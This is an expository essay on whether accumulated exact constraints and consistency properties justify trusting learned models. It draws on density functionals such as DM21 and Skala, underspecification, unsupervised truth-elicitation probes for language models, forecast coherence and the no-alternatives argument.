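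Kepp (2017), in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path*, objected that the conclusion was too general. The worst densities came from some functionals by one research group, and the test used only 14 very compact atoms and ions, so it was unclear whether errors close to such nuclei matter for chemistry. In *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), Kepp added that successive functionals can converge on the exact one without improving energy and density at every step. Medvedev and colleagues published a response, and later evidence supports part of each side's argument.

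Chen and colleagues compared the squared error in the density for eight functionals on 145 chemical species. All eight were hybrids, which mix in some exchange energy calculated from the electrons' orbitals. The mean error was 26.05 for the heavily fitted MN15 and 8.07 for its relative CF22D, compared with 1.35 for PBE0, a hybrid based on PBE. The problem therefore extends well beyond compact ions. But ωB97M-V, also fitted to a large database, had a mean error of 1.35 as well, so fitting does not always make densities worse.

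Chen and colleagues then made the density part of the fit. They evaluated a functional at an accurate density, estimated how far it would move the electrons, and penalised that shift in training. The shift is roughly minus the slope of the energy divided by its stiffness. They refitted the 59 adjustable constants of MN15's formula to 1,500 reaction energies while limiting the predicted shifts for 98 molecules. The mean density error on the 145 species fell to 1.19, and energies outside the fit also became more accurate. MN15's formula could therefore describe densities well, and its poor densities came from how its designers had fitted it.

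In a second experiment, small neural networks were added to PBE and SCAN and trained on only six energies, with or without 11 accurate densities.

| Functional | Energy error on 103 molecules (kcal/mol) | Density error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE with network, energies only | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE with network, energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN with network, energies only | 7.1 | 0.75 |
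| SCAN with network, energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Training on energies alone made both densities worse, as in Medvedev's survey, and nearly doubled SCAN's energy error. Adding the densities to the training data reversed both effects. This introduced no new theorem, but each density gives a value at every point in space, while an energy is a single number.

### DM21 and the fractional electron

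In 2021 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind released DM21, a neural-network functional aimed at a condition that most functionals violate. For a whole number N of electrons and a fraction δ, the exact energy lies on a straight line:

E(N + δ) = (1 − δ)E(N) + δE(N + 1).

A real system has a whole number of electrons, but a part of it can have a fractional number. If we pull apart H₂⁺, two protons sharing one electron, the symmetric density leaves half an electron on each proton. The total energy should equal that of one hydrogen atom, so each proton with its half electron should have half the atom's energy. Semilocal functionals typically give it a lower energy than this, which makes the separated pair far too stable.

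The developers taught DM21 this condition by example. According to *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022), they trained it on thousands of molecular systems and added simple systems with fractional charges and spins. The resulting functional separates H₂⁺, H₂ and N₂ correctly. *On the practical applicability of modern DFT functionals for chemical computations* (2025) gives DM21's mean error on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical tests, as 1.5 kcal/mol, compared with 3.6 for SCAN.

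Later evaluations were less favourable. The same paper warns that DM21's accurate energies do not guarantee accurate molecular shapes, and that no released version matches the speed its developers reported. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) cites work that found DM21 does not extrapolate to transition metals. Akashi, Sogal and Burke (2025) show a similar failure in a simpler setting in *Can machines learn density functionals?*, where a network trained on examples from one phase of a one-dimensional model gave wrong results in another.

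### Skala

Microsoft's Skala relies mainly on data. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained the current version on about 400,000 accurate energy differences. They built in only a few constraints by writing the functional as

E_xc = −¾(6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (n↑^(4/3) + n↓^(4/3)) f d³r.

Without f, this is the n^(4/3) formula after spin scaling. The network computes f, and limiting the size of f enforces the Lieb–Oxford bound. The design also gives the right scaling at high density and makes the energy of two distant molecules the sum of their separate energies. Unlike SCAN's factor, f at one point can depend on the density elsewhere. In a comparison on part of GMTKN55, allowing this dependence roughly halved the error.

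The table gives a weighted error on GMTKN55, whereas the figure for DM21 above is a simple average. The results for the first release come from the model card for *skala 1.0*, and the other figures come from Luise and colleagues.

| Functional | How its designers built it | Weighted error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | Constraints and reference systems | 7.25 |
| B97M-V | Semilocal formula fitted to data | 5.56 |
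| DM21 | Network with fractional-charge examples | 3.97 |
| Skala 1.0 | Network, about 150,000 energies | 3.89 |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid formula fitted to data | 3.23 |
| Skala 1.1 | Network, about 400,000 energies | 2.80 |

Skala's result is more impressive than DM21's because Luise and colleagues removed from its training data the molecules of three or more atoms that also occur in the test, while DM21 was trained on parts of the test. A more recent hybrid functional containing a neural network reached 2.47, also after training on parts of the test. Both the training data and the network's design changed between Skala's two releases, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone.

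Skala's weaknesses correspond to gaps in its constraints and data. On a set of problems like stretched H₂⁺, its mean error is 12.68 kcal/mol, compared with 8.67 for an older hybrid, M06-2X. Luise and colleagues do not list the fractional-charge condition among the constraints they built in. When they trained Skala only on molecules at rest and on reaction paths, it predicted molecular shapes no better than a GGA. After they added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules to the training data, its predictions matched or beat those of the best hybrids.

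They also tested whether Skala could learn a constraint from data. Correlation must increase the electrons' kinetic energy, because electrons move faster to avoid one another. A version trained only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms mostly violated this constraint for the atoms tested, but the version trained on all the data satisfied it. The result covers only a few atoms, and the constraint does not strictly apply to the type of calculation Skala uses.

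Skala does not follow the trend that Medvedev and colleagues found. Late in training, its energies improved together with its dipole moments, which measure how unevenly a molecule's charge is distributed. Its final dipole error was lower than that of every other functional in the comparison. This is good evidence that Skala's densities are accurate, although a dipole moment captures only one feature of a density.

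### Checking exact conditions by computer

The published code for a functional may violate, for some inputs, a condition that its designer meant it to satisfy. Pederson and Burke checked for such violations by evaluating functionals on a fine grid of inputs. SCAN and PBE passed all six conditions in their main comparison, including some that their designers had never imposed. LYP, a correlation functional that chemists have used in more than 100,000 applications, did not pass all six. For an artificial two-electron density, PBE gives a correlation energy of about −13 kcal/mol, while LYP gives +53, which is impossible because correlation energy cannot be positive.

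LYP's violations occur where the dimensionless gradient s is above about 1.7. In real atoms and molecules, these regions lie mostly in the thin outer tails of the density, which contribute little energy. Pederson and Burke conjecture that LYP never gives a positive correlation energy for realistic matter, which would explain why chemists can use it safely.

A grid can miss violations between its points, so Helal, Tao and colleagues (2024) used dReal, an automated solver for nonlinear formulas, in *Towards Verifying Exact Conditions for Implementations of Density Functional Approximations*. Their tool translates a functional's code into a formula, and dReal searches a given range for inputs that violate the condition. If dReal proves there are none, the condition holds throughout the range. If it finds a violation or runs out of time, the tool divides the range into smaller pieces and tries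 again.

They tested five functionals against seven conditions. Not every condition applies to every functional, so there were 31 cases.

| Functional | Proved | Proved for part of the range | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWN RPA | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AM05 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| PBE | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| LYP | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| SCAN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

LYP violated every condition that applies to it, including the requirement that correlation energy never be positive. PBE violated only an upper bound on the kinetic part of correlation, which theorists have conjectured but not proved, so the violation may not be a fault. For SCAN, the solver ran out of time on every condition. SCAN's code has more than 1,000 operations, and its formula is complicated partly because it satisfies so many constraints. As a result, the method could prove nothing about the functional with the most constraints.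 Skala, with 385,217 adjustable numbers, would be far harder to check.

### Constraints where data are scarce

Pederson and Burke argue that chemists can often ignore constraints for molecules because they have large databases of accurate molecular energies, and a functional that fits these data will satisfy many exact conditions for realistic molecules anyway. Comparably accurate data are scarce for solids, so constraints and reference systems such as the uniform gas have to take their place. *Physical exact conditions as regularizers for exchange-correlation in solids and surface chemistry* (Voss, 2026) uses exact conditions to guide fits for solids and surfaces.

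Artificial molecules, which chemists generate by placing atoms almost at random, show the same pattern. On a set of 43 of them, r²SCAN has a mean error of 14.7 kcal/mol. The fitted functionals B97M-V and ωB97X-V have errors of 36.0 and 33.1, although another fitted functional, ωB97M-V, has an error of 14.5. Skala's error is only 2.6, but its training data included other artificial molecules. Constraints helped where a functional had to extrapolate, but suitable training data helped more.

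Constraints can also stop an automated search from going wrong. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) describes AI agents that propose new functionals, and calls enforcing conditions such as spin symmetry "essential guardrails". It bases this on a comparison with searches that did not penalize violations.

Constraints come fairly close to determining a semilocal functional. Pederson and Burke report that when designers fit flexible semilocal functionals to molecular data but enforce many conditions at every point, the results tend to resemble SCAN. These functionals are also about as inaccurate as SCAN for molecules, despite the extra data. The large gains in accuracy came from considering a larger set of functions, such as Skala's nonlocal ones, and from having enough data to choose among them.

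This case therefore supports using proved constraints where data are missing, but not relying on them to identify the function. For example, r²SCAN and Skala both satisfy the Lieb–Oxford bound, but their mean errors for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms are 3.9 and 1.5 kcal/mol, respectively. Researchers could tell which was better only by comparing both with accurate reference energies.

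## The argument from accumulated properties to trust

Unlike the designers of density functionals, developers of neural networks often have no reference answers to compare a model with, and may have to judge it by its properties alone. The reasoning that would justify trusting it goes like this:

1. The correct function has every property on a list.
2. Training can produce only a restricted set of functions.
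3. The properties exclude different wrong functions.
4. Few wrong functions therefore have all the properties.
5. So a model with all the properties is probably acceptable, meaning close enough to the correct function on the inputs that matter.

The argument works only if the wrong functions that have all the properties are few compared with the acceptable ones. If three wrong functions and one acceptable one have all the properties, and training is equally likely to produce any of the four, a model with all the properties has a three-in-four chance of being wrong.

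### Ten tests

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the properties exclude different functions. Suppose training produces an acceptable function one time in a million, and ten tests each check for one property. Acceptable functions pass every test, and a tenth of the wrong functions pass any given test.

If the tests are independent, passing some of them does not make a wrong function more likely to pass the others. One wrong function in 10¹⁰ then passes all ten, and Bayes's rule gives

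P(acceptable, given ten passes) = 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9999.

If all ten tests exclude the same functions, the last nine add no evidence, and the result is 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹), or about 0.00001. The table also shows two intermediate cases.

| How the tests overlap | Wrong functions that pass all ten | Chance that a model that passes is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 0.9999 |
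| Independent, but 1 wrong function in 10,000 has a fault that no test detects | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| After the first, each test passes half of the wrong functions that remain | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.005 |
| All ten exclude the same functions | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |

In the second case, more tests of the same kind would not help, because the undetected fault would survive those as well.

Properties can overlap heavily even when they look unrelated. The requirement that flipping every input must flip the output keeps one in 65,536 of all functions of five bits, but one in eight of the 64 functions that ignore the order of the bits. Ignoring order already forces most of the outputs to agree with one another, so the flip requirement fixes only three more choices.

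Developers can estimate the overlap by building models with known faults and recording which tests each one fails. This is the best available method, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

### Built-in properties

A test also gives no evidence that a model is acceptable if the model was certain to pass it. A network with rotation invariance built into its layers passes a rotation test with probability 1, whether or not it is acceptable. By Bayes's rule, passing therefore leaves the probability that the network is acceptable unchanged.

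Building in a true property can still be useful, because it can change what training produces. If the architecture removes nine tenths of the wrong functions and none of the acceptable ones, the share of acceptable functions rises from one in a million to about one in 100,000. But testing for the property would have given the same tenfold gain, so the gain should be counted only once. Some methods, such as group averaging, can guarantee that a function passes the test without making acceptable functions any more common.

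Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a model is right when developers have trained the model on that test. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily a wrong model could pass, and training on the test makes that easier.

### Whether the correct function has the properties

A longer list of properties is also more likely to include one that the correct function lacks. If each of ten properties has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to the correct function, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten do is only 60 per cent. If the correct function lacks any of them, developers who keep training until a model has every property will reject every correct model.

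They can reduce this risk by listing only properties that are certain to hold, such as not depending on the choice of units. They can also tolerate small violations, but then more wrong functions will qualify. However, some properties hold only for some inputs. The answers to "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 91 not prime?" must be opposite, but "Is this tax fair?" may have no definite answer. A model that confidently gives opposite answers to that question and its negation has the property but is too confident.

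### Models that agree on the data

A classifier of 10-by-10 black-and-white images whose output is unchanged by quarter turns and reflections still has roughly 2⁹⁷ independent yes-or-no outputs. Ten independent tests that each pass a tenth of the candidate functions would narrow them down about as much as fixing 33 of those outputs. The argument therefore works only if training favours a much smaller set of functions.

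There is evidence that models trained from different random starts can learn similar functions. Two image generators that start from different random weights can produce nearly the same picture from the same noise. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models that differed only in the random choices made during training. The predictions first converged, then diverged, and finally began to converge again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words.

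But models can agree on ordinary data and disagree elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the classic account of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training.

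A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that two features of a microscope slide, u and v, always have equal values at one hospital, and that the correct diagnosis depends only on u. The score

wu + (1 − w)v

is then correct on every slide from that hospital, whatever the number w. Held-out slides from the same hospital cannot reveal w. At a second hospital, where u and v differ, only w = 1 always gives the right score.

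D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in realistic systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They changed only arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, then stress-tested the resulting models. The tests scored the models separately on subgroups, altered the inputs (for example, by adding noise to images), or compared pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. In every application, models that performed equally well on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests.

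These differences distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data lead every model to the same mistake. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Retraining with another seed would probably not fix that, because the marks did predict the diagnosis in the training images.

Underspecification undermines trust based on held-out accuracy alone, but it also gives developers a reason to collect more properties. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicitly testing every required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not guarantee. Their results also suggest that enforcing these requirements need not reduce held-out accuracy, which makes sense if some of the equally accurate models already behave as required.

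Later work has tried to measure the problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the number of different models that can satisfy a set of training constraints to gauge how far the task is from having a unique solution. When many models can, it calls for more information about the task. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to the statistics for comparing medical-imaging models, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

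### Truth and negation

For most questions that people ask a language model, we don't know a group of transformations comparable to the rotations of a slide, but we do know some rules of logic. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used one such rule, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, to try to find out what a model had learned about truth.

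Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. The language model reads both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average activations for each answer, so that the words "yes" and "no" are no longer the main difference. A simple formula called a probe then converts the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

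(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet this requirement, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Putting wrong answers into the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not lower its probe's accuracy.

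Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions perfectly, whereas Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. Let h be 1 for any set of questions and 0 for the rest. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms are zero. For n questions there are 2ⁿ choices of h. The general formula for functions on orbits gives the same number, because negation pairs the 2n statements into n orbits and leaves one free choice for each. Exchanging true and false throughout keeps both terms at zero, so Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the better accuracy.

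A defender can reply that the probe is only a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot produce most of these 2ⁿ labellings. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their proof does not show which feature a probe will learn, so they ran experiments to find out. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive dropped to chance, and many probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

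In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review. In another version, the prompt described Alice's attitude only in general terms, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts to which that attitude applied.

Consistency may have contributed little to the predictions. A standard method with no consistency condition, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues expect the underlying problem to affect more sophisticated methods too. A language model can represent a character's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the truth.

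*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features by sorting the activations into clusters and correcting each cluster separately. This helps only if the activations cluster by the distracting features and not by truth.

### Coherence with a pretrained model

A newer method gets much better results by asking for more than logical consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole set of examples at once and choose the labels with the highest score,

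α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is a constant. To calculate mutual predictability, they show the language model all the labels but one, take the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the missing label, and add up these values over all the examples. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labelled correct. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

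The table gives accuracy in per cent for models that learned from these labels, for contrast-consistent search, and for models that learned from external labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherence method | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

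The outside labels are the correct answers for the first two tasks and individual crowdworkers' judgments for the third. The coherence method did better than those judgments.

This result supports the idea that the right properties can replace correct answers less strongly than it first appears, because most of the success came from mutual predictability, which depends on what the language model has already learned. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task. On the task of choosing replies, the search nearly always gave every example the same label. The penalty was therefore needed mainly to exclude this trivial solution.

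Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain this theoretically in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They call a set of answers coherent if a pretrained model assigns the whole set high probability. Choosing coherent answers then works like preferring simple explanations, where the model's earlier training determines what counts as simple. They prove that the guaranteed accuracy is highest when the pretrained model is close to the process that generated the correct answers. In the illustration with ten tests, this would mean starting with a much higher share of acceptable functions than one in a million.

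The method therefore fails when nothing leads the language model to favour the right answers. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method's labels were no better than guesses, because labels based on some other idea of good poetry are just as coherent.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar failures in more practical settings. It does not test Wen and colleagues' full search, but it includes a simpler method that repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. It cites *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) for the finding that these labels are about as accurate as the full search's and take much less compute to produce.

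No method was reliable. When a prompt for a mathematics problem included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On a mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

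Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes and adding labelled examples from an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but neither solved the problem. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

### Coherent forecasts

Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because probability theory specifies exactly which sets of forecasts are consistent. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. Such forecasts are called coherent.

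*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from forecasts of a stock's return. A model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each separate range and a third against the combination makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

De Finetti's theorem does not determine which distribution is right. Andrews and Sarkar divide the possible returns into four ranges and ask for the probability of each of the 14 nontrivial combinations. Coherence reduces these 14 probabilities to 3 free numbers, since the probabilities of the four ranges determine the rest and must add up to one. It does not determine those 3 numbers, so a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is still coherent.

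More tests of coherence cannot remove this freedom. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem's "if and only if" means that a model with no Dutch book against its forecasts has already passed every possible test of coherence on those forecasts. Similar theorems cover choices as well as beliefs. A model that satisfies all their conditions behaves as if it had definite beliefs and goals, but Andrews warns that "both could be terrible".

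Partial checks let through even more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, such as that the forecasts for an event and its negation must add up to one. A forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy seven of the ten by answering 50 per cent to every question. Such a forecaster breaks, for example, the rule that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

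Even so, coherence can be good evidence of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 language models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though how strongly varied greatly between rules. For questions based on news articles, the three rules that the 50 per cent forecaster breaks had the highest correlations with accuracy, between 0.63 and 0.75 on one measure of inconsistency, while the rule about negation had a correlation of −0.36.

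A simple explanation for these correlations, which Paleka and colleagues partly accept, is that better language models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Coherence can therefore indicate a good model without causing its accuracy. If so, directly making a forecaster more coherent should not improve its accuracy much. They tested this by asking a model several related questions and adjusting its answers to remove the inconsistency. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

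Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make forecasts consistent in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They started with a version of GPT-5.1 that could search the news, and generated related questions for each original one. The table shows how each method changed the squared error on the original questions and the violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one.

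| Method | Change in squared error | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set (projection) | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model revise them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to revise them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every violation produced less accurate forecasts than simple averaging, and one of them made the original forecasts worse. The most accurate method left some violations in place. When Yuan and colleagues used that method but withheld the reasoning behind the original forecasts, the improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning helps to work out which one. Projection removes the inconsistency without using the reasoning.

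A model can also be coherent under some conditions and incoherent under others. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could make incoherence ten times larger. Passing ten tests therefore shows that a model has ten properties on inputs like those in the tests, but not that it has them on other inputs.

### No alternatives

Developers who accept that the properties are true and different still need a reason to think that few wrong functions remain. They cannot list all the functions, but they can search for a wrong one that has every property. If a long search finds none, that seems to be evidence for their model.

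*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) analyses the same reasoning about scientific theories. Some theories, such as string theory, make characteristic predictions that experiments are far from being able to test. Scientists may still come to trust such a theory because they have tried hard to find an alternative and failed.

Let k be the unknown number of alternatives that satisfy the known constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions, and let yₖ be the probability of each k. Let tₖ be the probability that the theory agrees with all past and future observations if there are k alternatives, and fₖ the probability that a search finds none of them. Dawid and colleagues assume that neither tₖ nor fₖ increases with k, and that each sometimes falls. They also assume that if we already knew k, a failed search would tell us nothing more about the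 theory. If T means that the theory is right in this sense and F that the search failed, then

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ yₖtₖfₖ − (Σ yₖtₖ)(Σ yₖfₖ) > 0.

The difference is positive because tₖ and fₖ fall together, so they are positively correlated. A failed search therefore makes the theory more probable.

How much a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose there are either no alternatives or nine, with equal probability. The theory is certain to be right if there are none and has one chance in ten if there are nine, so its probability before the search is 0.55. If a search would miss all nine alternatives one time in five, failure to find any raises the probability to 0.85. If the problem is so hard that a search would miss them 19 times out of 20, failure raises it only to 0.56. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge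 that a search may fail because the problem is too hard, and note that failure may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the argument cannot convince anyone who does not already accept that theories can gain support without direct evidence. Tushar Menon argued that it gives a theory much support only if we choose implausible probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required probabilities are reasonable in a field with a record of success. Another problem is that scientists have often failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, attributes this problem of unconceived alternatives to Kyle Stanford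 and considers it deep.

The Higgs boson is the best example in the argument's favour. According to Dawid and colleagues, physicists had believed since the 1980s that only some form of the Higgs mechanism could explain the data, so they expected to find evidence of it, and in 2012 they did. But they had trusted the general mechanism without having much confidence in any particular version of it.

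The argument requires some chance that the number of alternatives is finite. Physicists can grant that chance, but for learned functions we often know that the number is infinite. There are infinitely many ways to satisfy the constraints on the density functional SCAN, for instance, as its designers acknowledged. The argument can apply only if we treat functions as the same when they nearly agree on every input that matters. Dawid and colleagues similarly count theories that differ only in the value of a constant as one theory.

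On that definition, developers have an advantage over physicists, because they can produce alternatives by training again. But repeated training or sampling may be a poor way to find them. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined programs that language models wrote from incomplete task descriptions. For 50 to 73 per cent of these tasks in one collection, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved alike, even though the description allowed more than one reading. A search that finds no alternatives is more informative if it rewards models for disagreeing with one another while keeping all the required properties.
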